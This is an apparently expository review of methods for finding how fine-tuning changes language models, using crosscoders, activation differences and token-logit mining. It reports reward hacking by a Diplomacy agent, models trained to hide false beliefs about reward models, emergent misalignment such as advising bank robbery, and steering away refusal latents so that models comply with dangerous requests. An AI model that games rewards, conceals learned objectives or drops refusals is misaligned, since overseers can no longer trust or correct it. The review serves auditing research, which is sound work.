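No one has a list of the concepts that real models lack, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. Without using the crosscoder, they train a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's, a technique called model stitching. They use it to translate a latent's vector from its own model into the other one. They then steer each model with its version of the vector while it answers three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the effects are from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the effect didn't carry over at all.

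One experiment compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, sampling 500 latents per category and keeping only those that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect. The DFC's exclusive latents more often scored 5, and much less often scored 1, than those of an ordinary crosscoder. Shared latents had almost identical scores under the two methods. An ordinary crosscoder has few strongly exclusive latents. Even the 500 that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89.

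A high score shows that the translation failed, but not necessarily that the models differ. One example from Jiralerspong and Bricken is a Llama latent for floating islands, which gets the maximum score of 5. With the original vector, Llama begins to describe itself as a floating island resort. With the translated vector, Qwen repeats that "the user is the user". Qwen presumably has some representation of islands. The linear map may have translated this vector badly because it learns to fit activations on average and floating islands are rare.

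### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Most of the exclusive latents don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, as Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge. To look for the ones that do, they had Claude label every latent and flag those that might relate to harm, then they steered with the promising ones.

Qwen had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's vector makes it write something like propaganda, and subtracting the vector makes its answer more truthful. Narrower latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and the accusation that Chinese loans are a "debt trap". Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, and steering with it turns a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. On 30 prompts, steering with either of these two main latents strongly affected the model it came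 from and barely affected the other. An ordinary crosscoder produced only one version of the party latent, and it was less exclusive to Qwen.

The other comparison was between GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had trained further. The DeepSeek model had its own party latent. GPT-OSS had a latent that makes it say it is ChatGPT, and another that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Adding the copyright vector makes the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When the vector is subtracted, the model attempts to reproduce copyrighted text, though it mostly invents the text.

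The copyright latent is the most relevant of these to unexpected discovery, because the researchers hadn't known about the behaviour, whereas they had expected the political latents from earlier work. They didn't test whether a simpler method would also have found the copyright refusals. A language model comparing the two models' answers to requests for song lyrics might well have detected them, if somebody had thought to include such requests.

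The findings also vary somewhat between training runs. In three runs that differed only in their random starting point, the broad party latent appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two. Versions that reserved only 1 or 3 percent of the latents for each model found both latents but missed some of the narrower Chinese topics. Training one DFC and finding no differences therefore doesn't show that the models have none.

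### Should an audit prefer recall?

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that more false positives are acceptable in safety audits because a missed feature could be dangerous, while auditors can rule out a spurious one with further tests. This is reasonable if the tests are easy to run and accurate, but neither is guaranteed.

Suppose a cautious method returns 100 latents, of which 10 mark real differences, and a DFC returns 2,000, of which 16 do. A follow-up test passes every real difference and 5 percent of the spurious ones. That leaves the cautious method with 10 real differences and about 5 spurious ones, and the DFC with 16 real differences and about 99 spurious ones. A team with time to investigate all of the DFC's roughly 115 candidates should prefer the DFC, because it yields six more real differences. A team with time for only 20 candidates would probably find fewer real differences with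 the DFC than with the cautious method.

The tests took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each pair of models to label and score the latents. Cheaper models would reduce the cost, but people would still have to read the latents that pass.

Filtering can also undo the DFC's gain in recall. The prompt that flags latents lists known concerns such as censorship, deception and medical misinformation. It also has a catch-all for other concerning behaviour, but a strange latent whose examples look harmless will probably not get through. Steering tests remove more latents. Those for the Falun Gong in Qwen and for conflicts with Native Americans in Llama had clear examples but no consistent steering effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that these are narrower or merely correlated parts of broader features, which may be true. An auditor needs to know how many real differences get through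 the whole process, but the simulation measures only the step before the filters.

### New features and rotated ones

Fine-tuning can also change the direction that represents a concept. In principle, a crosscoder handles this well because a shared latent can have a different direction in each model. Lindsey and colleagues found that nearly all shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. A search based on relative norm would miss these latents, because their two vectors can be equally long.

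The ambiguity is worse when a crosscoder has also split the concept into two latents. Latent scaling looks for the concept in the base model only along the chat model's direction. If fine-tuning has turned that direction by an angle $\theta$ without changing its strength, then in the simplest case the ratio is

$$\nu = \cos\theta$$

If a concept's direction rotates by 80 degrees between the base and chat models, the ratio for the reconstruction is 0.17. Any rotation of more than 60 degrees brings this ratio below the cut-off of 0.5, so the latent is classified as chat-specific even though the base model already had the concept. Searching for pairs of latents with similar directions would miss the match for the same reason. BatchTopK makes such splits less likely but doesn't rule them out. Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish a newly learned latent from an existing one that now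 fires on different inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* considers rotation an open problem for all methods of this kind and recommends treating every model-exclusive feature as a hypothesis.

For models with different architectures, "rotated" has little meaning, since their activations share no axes. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore make the narrower claim that Qwen has a direction for party alignment with no linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still contain accurate information about the party's positions. The claim also doesn't establish whether Qwen's developers trained the behaviour deliberately or it came from the training data.

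### What steering can prove

Steering is much better causal evidence than a feature's label, but steering strongly along a direction may disturb several features at once or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. If Qwen writes propaganda when researchers add a vector, that doesn't by itself show that the vector explains Qwen's ordinary answers.

Subtracting a vector usually reveals more about a model's ordinary behaviour than adding one. GPT-OSS stops refusing when researchers subtract the copyright vector, which suggests that its refusals depend on that direction, although its answers also become much less coherent. Subtracting the party vector makes Qwen answer a question it normally refuses. Subtracting the American exceptionalism vector from Llama had no interpretable effect. Steering can push Llama towards claims of American superiority, but there is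 less reason to think that this latent shapes its unsteered answers.

Steering one model with a feature does not show that the other model lacks it. To show that, researchers would have to search the other model for any direction with the same effect, but the exclusivity score tests only the direction that the linear map suggests. Likewise, a latent may steer a fine-tuned model and have no counterpart in the crosscoder's representation of the base model, even though the base model has a direction that would produce the same behaviour.

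## Finding known changes in fine-tuned models

Researchers often test diffing methods on model organisms, because they know what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. A method passes if it recovers that change by comparing the original and fine-tuned models, without being given the change in advance. SAEs have done well on such tests. However, narrow fine-tuning often affects a model so strongly that researchers can identify the subject of the fine-tuning just by subtracting one model's average activations from the other's.

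### The toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, or on wrong advice about a single subject such as health, law or car maintenance. The model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

The researchers already knew about the bad behaviour. What they wanted to discover was the concept inside the model that produced it. They searched in four steps:

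1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit the behaviour, and recorded the activations of an SAE with 2.1 million latents.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment, and tuned the strength for each so that at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent. They then chose the ten strongest latents.
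4. They subtracted the ten from the misaligned models to see whether the behaviour went away, and read the texts that activate them.

The latent with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without limits. The researchers call it the "toxic persona". Adding it makes GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it suppresses misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm. The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned about such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplified them because they are the sort of characters who would give it.

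The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the latent's activation rose substantially with only 5 percent bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The misalignment test detected a problem only at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with a single latent made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 percent of answers and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on one model or one SAE.

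### How much the researchers already knew

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward audit. They knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts to elicit it and a grader to detect it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the misaligned latents were likely to be among the biggest changes.

They therefore repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. These ranks are impressive in a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, and a person could read a hundred labels in an afternoon. But two of the ten latents dropped out of the top thousand.

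Wang and colleagues needed a test for misalignment to do the third step, though. Without one, they wouldn't have known which behaviour to look for when steering, and someone would have had to notice that four latents out of a hundred looked suspicious. They say they don't know how well an unsupervised version of that step would work.

The selection also complicates the causal evidence. If researchers steer with a thousand directions and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment, some of the ten may appear to have large effects even if the original ranking was uninformative. Steering with a thousand randomly chosen latents would show how much the ranking contributed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) requires matched random controls for its own causal claims. It also extracts its persona directions before any misaligned model exists, which is better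 evidence that the persona predates the misalignment.

Wang and colleagues write that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions. This is useful testimony from people who tried both, but it isn't a controlled comparison.

### Subtracting the averages

A much simpler method came out a few months later. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run 10,000 random web texts through the original and fine-tuned models. At each of the first five tokens, they average the difference between the activations at the middle layer:

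$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big)$$

Averaging removes the part of the difference that varies from text to text. Suppose the difference is (0.5, 1.0) on one text and (0.5, −1.0) on another. The average is (0.5, 0), the shift the two texts share. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks random variation by a factor of about 100.

The method, called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), then turns the average difference into words in three ways. The logit lens converts the difference into scores for tokens. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt in which the model has been repeating words, so that the model outputs words for whatever the vector represents. Third, the researchers use the difference to steer the fine-tuned model. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum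 physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

They tested the lens on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that bakers should bake cakes at 450 degrees.
- Six had emergent misalignment from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports.
- Six played a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word without saying it.
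- One had come to love cats through training on nothing but sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

### An agent that guesses and a model that grades

A list of tokens such as "cake" and "culinary" has to be interpreted, and a researcher who knows what the model was fine-tuned to do may read too much into it. Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore gave the lens results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the fine-tuning objective. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. GPT-5-mini then graded the agent's description from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the true objective.

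The grading criteria depend on the type of organism. For false facts, a 2 means the agent identified the subject, and higher grades require specific facts. For emergent misalignment, a 2 means the agent identified the subject or recognized that the advice was bad. The control agents had no lens results, but they saw both models' ordinary answers to the 20 prompts that the researchers used for steering.

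| Agent | Prompts it could send | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens makes a large difference. Minder, Slocum and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different agent model and two more graders, and neither change had a clear effect on the result. Still, for most organisms even the best agent identified the subject but missed most of the details. For example, an agent earns a 2 for reporting that "this model has learned something about baking", but an auditor would want to know which false facts it learned.

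The control was also fairly weak, since it could send only 50 prompts while the lens used 10,000 texts. Kempf and colleagues found the harmful advice of a similar financial model organism by comparing answers to 1,000 prompts, without using its internal activity. The agent also knows that there is an objective to find, so its grades don't show how often it would invent one for two models that hardly differ.

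### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to detect

Oddly, a model trained on cake recipes has cake-related activations even while reading the start of a random web page. Minder, Slocum and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can lower its loss by favoring baking-related text whatever the input.

They tested this by removing the shift. Let $P$ be the projection onto the direction $\bar\delta$. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with

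$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}$$

This restores the original model's value along one direction and leaves the rest of the fine-tuned activation unchanged. For example, if $\bar\delta$ points along the horizontal axis, an original activation of (1, 1.5) and a fine-tuned activation of (3, 2) give (1, 2). This replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The result for the third, Gemma, was unclear, because replacing the value along almost any direction did some damage.

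The shift is strong enough to mask much larger changes. The researchers also compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training, so the difference also included the effects of chat training. The agent identified the false facts roughly as well as before. Chat training on its own left little or no trace that the lens could detect.

They then mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. Even one ordinary text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2. However, dilution can also weaken the fine-tuned behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces vanished at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also believed the false facts less.

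These results change how we should interpret any success on a narrow organism. If an SAE has a latent for baking that is more active after fine-tuning, the SAE may have found the same constant shift that the lens finds by subtraction. The results are also relevant to earlier work in which researchers recovered a planted behaviour from a model's internal activity.

Two later papers on building model organisms address this problem. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses the lens as a quality check, measuring what share of the lens's tokens reveal the planted behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gives models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. It varies the training objective, whether the quirk's data is mixed with other data, and whether the model is trained on that data during its main training or afterwards. It finds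 that these choices strongly affect how interpretable the organism is. A method's score on one organism may therefore reflect how the organism was trained as much as the method itself.

### A crosscoder built for small changes

Ordinary crosscoders do badly at finding the changes made by narrow fine-tuning. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (March 2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues attribute this to the crosscoders' bias toward features that both models share, which matters more here because the change is small as well as specific to one model.

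Suppose both models' activations contain a shared part of length 10, and fine-tuning adds a shift of length 0.5 to one of them. Leaving out the shift adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the reconstruction error. Getting the shared part wrong by 10 percent adds 1 for each model, and the total of 2 is eight times as large.

Delta-Crosscoder changes the training in three ways. It adds a delta loss, which scores how well the latents rebuild the difference between the two activations. With $a$ for the original model's activation and $b$ for the fine-tuned model's,

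$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\right\rVert_2^2$$

Subtracting $a$ from $b$ cancels the shared part and leaves only the shift. The zero keeps a designated set of shared latents from contributing, so the remaining latents, $z_\Delta$, must account for the difference.

The two sets of latents also have separate sparsity budgets. The shared latents make up only a fifth of the dictionary, but twice as many of them can be active at once as non-shared latents. If both budgets are full, the average shared latent is active about eight times as often as the average non-shared one. The separate budgets still guarantee some active slots for rare features that would otherwise not be selected.

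The third change is to the training text. The researchers take 200,000 prompts, have the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and run every prompt and answer through both models. They call these texts contrastive pairs. They expect the models' activations to differ most where their behaviour does.

It isn't clear which change matters most. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005, so in the example above, it would add about 0.001 to the existing penalty of 0.25 for missing the shift. The real balance depends on the scale of each loss, but the separate budget may well matter more. The reported ablations vary the training data and dictionary size, but don't remove the delta loss or the separate budgets.

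### Ten organisms and three latents each

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten organisms of the four types used in the lens study. For each organism, they chose the three non-shared latents whose relative decoder norms leaned most toward the fine-tuned model. They steered both models with each latent, using open prompts such as "What's on your mind?", and read the texts that most activated that latent.

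At least one latent passed for every organism. In the baking organism, one latent made the model bring up oven temperatures in unrelated conversations. The same latent made the original model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a claim that model normally denies. Every organism with emergent misalignment had one latent that controlled harmful answers and another that controlled refusals. Adding the refusal latent made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with dangerous ones.

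Other results were weaker. In the guessing game, no amount of steering made the model say the secret word, "gold", although texts containing the word activated one of the latents. The latent for the cat-loving model had little consistent effect on open prompts. When the researchers added it to the original model and asked about animals, its answers expressed affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

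The older crosscoders did worse. One with designated shared latents succeeded on six of the ten organisms, and a BatchTopK crosscoder set to 400 active latents succeeded on four. The paper lists five successes for a BatchTopK crosscoder set to 200, but its error rates are based on four. Delta-Crosscoder is clearly ahead with either count.

### What counts as a false positive

*Delta-Crosscoder* reports a false-positive rate of 0 percent for its own method and 40 to 60 percent for the others. The paper counts a false positive whenever a method finds no latent that passes the causal tests for an organism, which would normally be called a false negative.

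A false positive would usually mean a flagged latent that is unrelated to the fine-tuning. The method flags three latents for each of ten organisms, or 30 in total. If only one latent per organism were related to the fine-tuning, 20 of the 30 would be false positives in this sense, but the paper's rate would still be 0 percent. The true number is probably lower than 20, since several organisms had two working latents, but the paper reports that in most settings only the top-ranked latent had a systematic effect.

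The null test is better evidence about false alarms. The researchers trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal length, and none of these latents passed the causal tests. This is an advantage over the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which can't give this kind of null result.

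However, the gap between a null result and a real one may be small. For one organism, the paper gives the most extreme norm as 52.5, presumably a percentage, and calls this comparable to its other runs. A relative norm of 0.525 means the latent's vector is about 11 percent longer in the fine-tuned model. In the null test, the most extreme latent's vector was about 2 percent longer. With a single null run, we can't tell how often chance would produce a latent that seems to reflect a real change.

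Comparing identical models is also the easiest possible null test, because their activations match on every token and there is no difference for the delta loss to explain. A harder test would compare two copies of a model, each trained briefly on a different sample of ordinary web text. Their activations would differ everywhere, but a good method should report no new behaviour.

### Access to the fine-tuning data

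By default, Delta-Crosscoder's training text includes the model organism's fine-tuning data. Someone auditing another company's model would rarely have this data, and if they did, they could simply read it.

Kassem and colleagues repeated the training without the fine-tuning data for emergent misalignment and for a model organism that falsely claims Kansas voters approved an abortion ban. They found the same kinds of latents, but the steering results were less consistent. In the fine-tuned Kansas model, steering with the main latent produced the false claim even when they subtracted it, whereas subtracting it had suppressed the claim in the original experiment.

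The data also matters for the comparison with the Activation Difference Lens. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 the five texts that most activated a latent and two steered answers, asked it to infer the objective of the fine-tuning, and scored its guesses on the scale from the lens study. Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as the lens on false facts and emergent misalignment. Both got full marks on the guessing game, and the lens scored higher on the cat-loving model.

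If some of those five texts came from the fine-tuning data, they gave GPT-5.2 part of the answer. This seems likely for the cat-loving model, since the texts that activated its latent closely matched the number sequences it was trained on. The lens used only random web text and the models themselves. However, Kassem and colleagues compared their method with the lens's best score on each task, which favours the lens.

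The Delta-Crosscoder paper also argues that its method needs less analysis because it doesn't depend on an agent questioning the models, but the lens got 82 percent of organisms to a grade of 2 without any questions. Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens for each pair of models, while the lens averages over 50,000 token positions. In return, the crosscoder gives separate latents, such as the ones for harm and refusal, where the lens gives one average direction per position.

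### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning boosts

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, don't use internal activity. Their method, from August 2026, compares logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

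They run both models over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, they note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then keep the 100 tokens noted most often.

This can reveal changes that don't appear in the models' answers. Suppose "cake" has a probability of one in a million after "The weather today is", and fine-tuning raises its logit by 2. That multiplies its odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so its probability is still about 1 in 135,000, and it would almost never appear in a sampled answer. But if its logit rises this much at thousands of positions, "cake" will be high on the list.

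A single list mixes everything that changed. To separate the changes, Kocher and colleagues put the largest increases in a table $M$, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and factorise it into two smaller tables without negative entries:

$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ gives the strength of each topic at each position. In a test on a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code, one topic was mostly baking terms in English and Chinese, and another was mostly code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. This topic reflected a real but unintended effect of the training.

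### Diluted training and hidden biases

Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with the lens on versions of the baking organism fine-tuned on different mixes of text, from synthetic documents alone to twice as much ordinary text as synthetic documents. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent that saw its tokens got higher grades. This comparison is the most realistic because it includes the diluted organisms on which the lens had failed.

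It has two weaknesses. All the organisms were versions of one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, with one set of false facts. The researchers also used the logit lens version of the lens, although Minder, Slocum and colleagues had found that Patchscope gave better results. The two papers share authors and software, so the choice probably wasn't careless, but it makes the gap harder to interpret.

A harder case was a version of Llama 3.3 70B from an auditing game. It had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as any recipe with chocolate, and had then been trained to hide them. Kocher and colleagues made a single pass over web text and found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "atomic".

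A related token gives an auditor much less information than a hypothesis would. "Kotlin" points to a programming language, but the belief was that reward models penalise a particular feature of it. The researchers also had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and some matches are loose, such as "Tech" for a belief about urging people to follow technology. "Perl" and "copper", which count as matches, were boosted at 7 to 8 percent of positions, but so were common words like "for" and "in". An auditor couldn't tell from the frequencies alone which of these to pursue, although "Perl" is more surprising in ordinary web text than "for".

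The choice of text also matters. Multilingual text brought out words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. School maths problems brought out "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who used only English web pages would have missed both.

As a side effect, dilution with ordinary web text often boosted pornographic tokens, perhaps because it partly undid earlier training that had suppressed them. A developer would want to know about this change, but a judge that scores tokens by their relevance to baking gives these tokens no credit.

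### No common test

We can't reliably rank the methods from these results. Diff Mining beats the lens and Delta-Crosscoder roughly matches it, but the comparisons used different organisms, different versions of the lens and different information for the graders. Kocher and colleagues ran no SAE or crosscoder, and Kassem and colleagues reported no results on diluted organisms. The table shows which kinds of test each study reported.

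| Test | Delta-Crosscoder | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, undiluted organisms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organisms diluted with ordinary text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two planted subjects in one model | No | No | Yes |
| Two identical models | Yes | No | No |

The missing results for diluted organisms matter most for SAEs. A crosscoder with separate latents might detect a behaviour that appears only in certain contexts, when the average shift is too weak for the lens, which would justify training one. It might equally fail as older crosscoders did, because dilution makes the change even smaller and rarer.

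### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use model organisms whose training data is mostly unrelated to the planted behaviour. Researchers would have to check that the models still show the behaviour despite the unrelated data, since otherwise failing to find it wouldn't count against a method. They would also need to use several training recipes, because *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the recipe matters a lot.

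Each organism should have several planted changes, because real fine-tuning changes several things at once. With only one, a method can get a perfect score by reporting the largest difference it finds. A model that has learned false facts about baking, a habit of flattery and a rare response to a trigger phrase can be used to test whether a method also finds the smaller changes.

The tests should include some pairs with no planted change, without identifying them to the method or the agent. Some of these pairs should be identical copies, and others should be models trained on different samples of ordinary text. If a method identified the right behaviour in 18 of 20 organisms but also reported a new behaviour in 15 of 20 pairs with no planted change, none of the success rates in these studies would reveal the problem. Scoring each reported change separately would also help, as long as somebody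 checks the unplanted ones against the models before marking them wrong.

Finally, every method should have the same access. If a crosscoder can train on the fine-tuning data, a language model should be able to read and summarise that data. If the lens can use 10,000 texts, the agent that sees only the model's answers should get more than 50 prompts. The same agent and grader should then judge each method's output, and the compute each method used should be reported alongside its grade.

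## Whether people find the hypotheses new and useful

Most of the tests so far use a language model, a regression or an answer key to evaluate the hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues had language models rate how interesting their hypotheses were, and Movva and colleagues checked whether theirs added predictive power to earlier findings. Neither measure shows that a person learned anything.

There is little evidence from people, and most of it comes from small panels that rate how helpful a hypothesis is. The three researchers who rated the properties found in human preference data were one such panel. *Position* also reports that raters found the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs more helpful than those from competing methods. Two studies from 2026 used more demanding tests. One tested whether people could use the hypotheses to predict a model's behaviour, and the other had specialists compare two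 ways of selecting latents.

### Grouping latents in a game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers fight over Europe. Players negotiate by message and then submit their moves simultaneously. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a language-model agent's behaviour changed as it learned to play France by trial and error, with rewards for doing well. The training produced 1,800 transcripts of about 50,000 tokens each, which was too much to read by hand.

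Yan and colleagues ran the agent's text through a reader model, Gemma 3 27B, with an SAE of about 262,000 latents. They added up each latent's activation over a transcript and measured how closely the total tracked the stage of training. A language model then labelled the latents whose totals tracked it best and rated how interesting each was, from 1 to 5. They dropped those rated below 3.

Many of the remaining latents, such as one for possessive pronouns, meant little individually. A language model therefore sorted the latents into themes and wrote one hypothesis per theme, in a step called Meta-Autointerp. The latents in a theme had to all rise or all fall, and the description had to quote specific words. For example, possessive pronouns, verbs such as "coordinate" and phrases such as "I propose" might together suggest that the agent is learning to build alliances. In one actual theme,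 four latents showed the agent talking increasingly like Napoleon.

For comparison, a language model without an SAE summarised each transcript, summarised the summaries for each batch of training, and proposed hypotheses from the result.

### A test that gives away part of the answer

To test a hypothesis automatically, Yan and colleagues showed language models two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. The models answered with and without the hypothesis. A hypothesis passed if it changed significantly more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Of the grouped hypotheses, 90 percent passed, compared with 45 percent of those from single latents and 21 percent of those from summaries.

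However, only one of the two excerpts was chosen at random. The other came from passages that strongly activated the latents in question. Suppose the agent mentions Napoleon in 5 percent of passages throughout training. If the late excerpt always mentions him and the early one rarely does, a judge who has read "mentions of Napoleon increase" will nearly always be right, even though the rate of mentions never changed.

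When Yan and colleagues instead chose both excerpts at random, the average gain in accuracy fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 points for latents and stayed at 8.3 for summaries. That is reassuring about the average, but they don't report how many of the grouped hypotheses would still pass.

### What developers liked and what readers could use

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They answered yes or no on whether each hypothesis was helpful and whether its meaning was clear.

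| Source of the hypotheses | Passed the automatic test | Rated helpful | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | 21% | 90% | 86% |
| Single latents | 45% | 63% | 72% |
| Grouped latents | 90% | 85% | 83% |

The summaries did best with the developers, despite doing worst on the automatic test. With three raters, their lead over the grouped latents is too small to mean much, but they clearly weren't the worst. The instructions may have helped the summaries a little, because the example they gave of a helpful hypothesis was that the agent increasingly "uses strategic deception to mislead opponents about intentions", and one of the summary hypotheses was about exactly this.

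In the other user study, 32 volunteers tried the prediction task themselves. Each was meant to judge five pairs of excerpts without a hypothesis and then the same five pairs with one. The study covered 12 hypotheses from grouped latents and 6 from summaries, and collected 277 answers. Without a hypothesis, people were right about 48 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses raised accuracy above that level, as did one of the six from summaries. Everybody answered correctly with the best hypothesis, that the agent increasingly uses possessive language to claim territory. People were right only 25 percent of the time with the hypothesis about deception, which closely resembles the model example of helpfulness. Yan and colleagues conclude that hypotheses that seem interesting and helpful may be "worse than useless" to people.

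The numbers for individual hypotheses are very noisy because 32 people can give at most 160 answers with a hypothesis, or about nine per hypothesis. With eight answers each, guessing would often produce scores 18 points above or below 50 percent, and occasionally 35 points. Only three or four of the 18 hypotheses moved accuracy by that much. Each reported gain is also a difference from the same 48 percent, so a hypothesis that happened to come with difficult excerpts looks worse than it is.

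People also scored oddly low, at 0, 20 and 25 percent, with the three hypotheses that predicted a behaviour would become rarer. They may have lost track of the predicted direction, or the excerpts may have been misleading. Without these three, average accuracy was about 60 percent with the SAE hypotheses and 42 percent with the summary ones, so the SAE's advantage doesn't depend on them, though it is still based on few answers.

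Yan and colleagues suggest that the short excerpts put the summary hypotheses at a greater disadvantage. This is plausible, since a passage of 250 tokens can show a royal title but seldom shows a deception, which requires a promise and a later betrayal. The developers knew the whole game, and may have been right that the deception hypothesis would help them. Some SAE hypotheses had a similar problem. The hypothesis that the agent increasingly used foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because several pairs of excerpts contained no foreign language.

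### Duplicate diary entries

The agent received a small reward for each message it sent during certain phases of the game, and one latent showed that it had learned to send duplicates. This is reward hacking, in which a model collects reward in a way its developers didn't intend. The duplicate messages were not very surprising given the reward rule, but when Yan and colleagues investigated, they found that the agent had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which brought no reward. A simple text search confirmed both behaviors.

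The duplicated text in the diary is the study's best candidate for a real discovery, because the people who knew the system didn't expect it. They suggest that a rewarded habit can spread to similar unrewarded actions, although they saw this in only one environment. A program that counts repeated text could also have found the duplicates, if someone had thought to run it on the diary.

The SAE also helped explain a failed training run. Until batch 9, the failed run earned about the same reward as a successful one. From batch 6, a latent for correctly ending a phase of the game became more active in the successful run but stayed flat in the failed one. A developer watching that latent would have had three batches' warning, but the researchers found it by comparing the two runs after they knew which one had failed.

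### Adding the hypotheses to a prompt

Yan and colleagues also gave the hypotheses to an untrained agent. They added ten behaviours to its prompt, each with three example messages from the transcripts, and had it play France. It scored 43.65 on average, 14.2 percent higher than the 38.20 the same model averaged with the standard prompt.

They report ten games with each prompt and a significant difference ($t = 2.91$, $p = 0.006$). These figures don't fit together. With standard deviations of 8.06 and 2.24 and $n$ games per prompt,

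$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{(8.06^2 + 2.24^2)/n}}$$

This gives 2.91 if $n$ is 20, but 2.06 if $n$ is 10, which is just short of significance at the 0.05 level. Either there were more games than the paper describes or the evidence is weaker than it appears.

Even if the improvement is real, it may have little to do with the SAE. Two of the ten behaviours, a focus on attacking Germany and a willingness to take risks, match hypotheses from the summaries. The prompt also contained thirty sample messages from a trained player, which might help regardless of the headings they appear under. A fair control would have been a prompt of the same length with ordinary strategy advice, or with the same messages and no hypotheses.

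### When an effect reverses between subgroups

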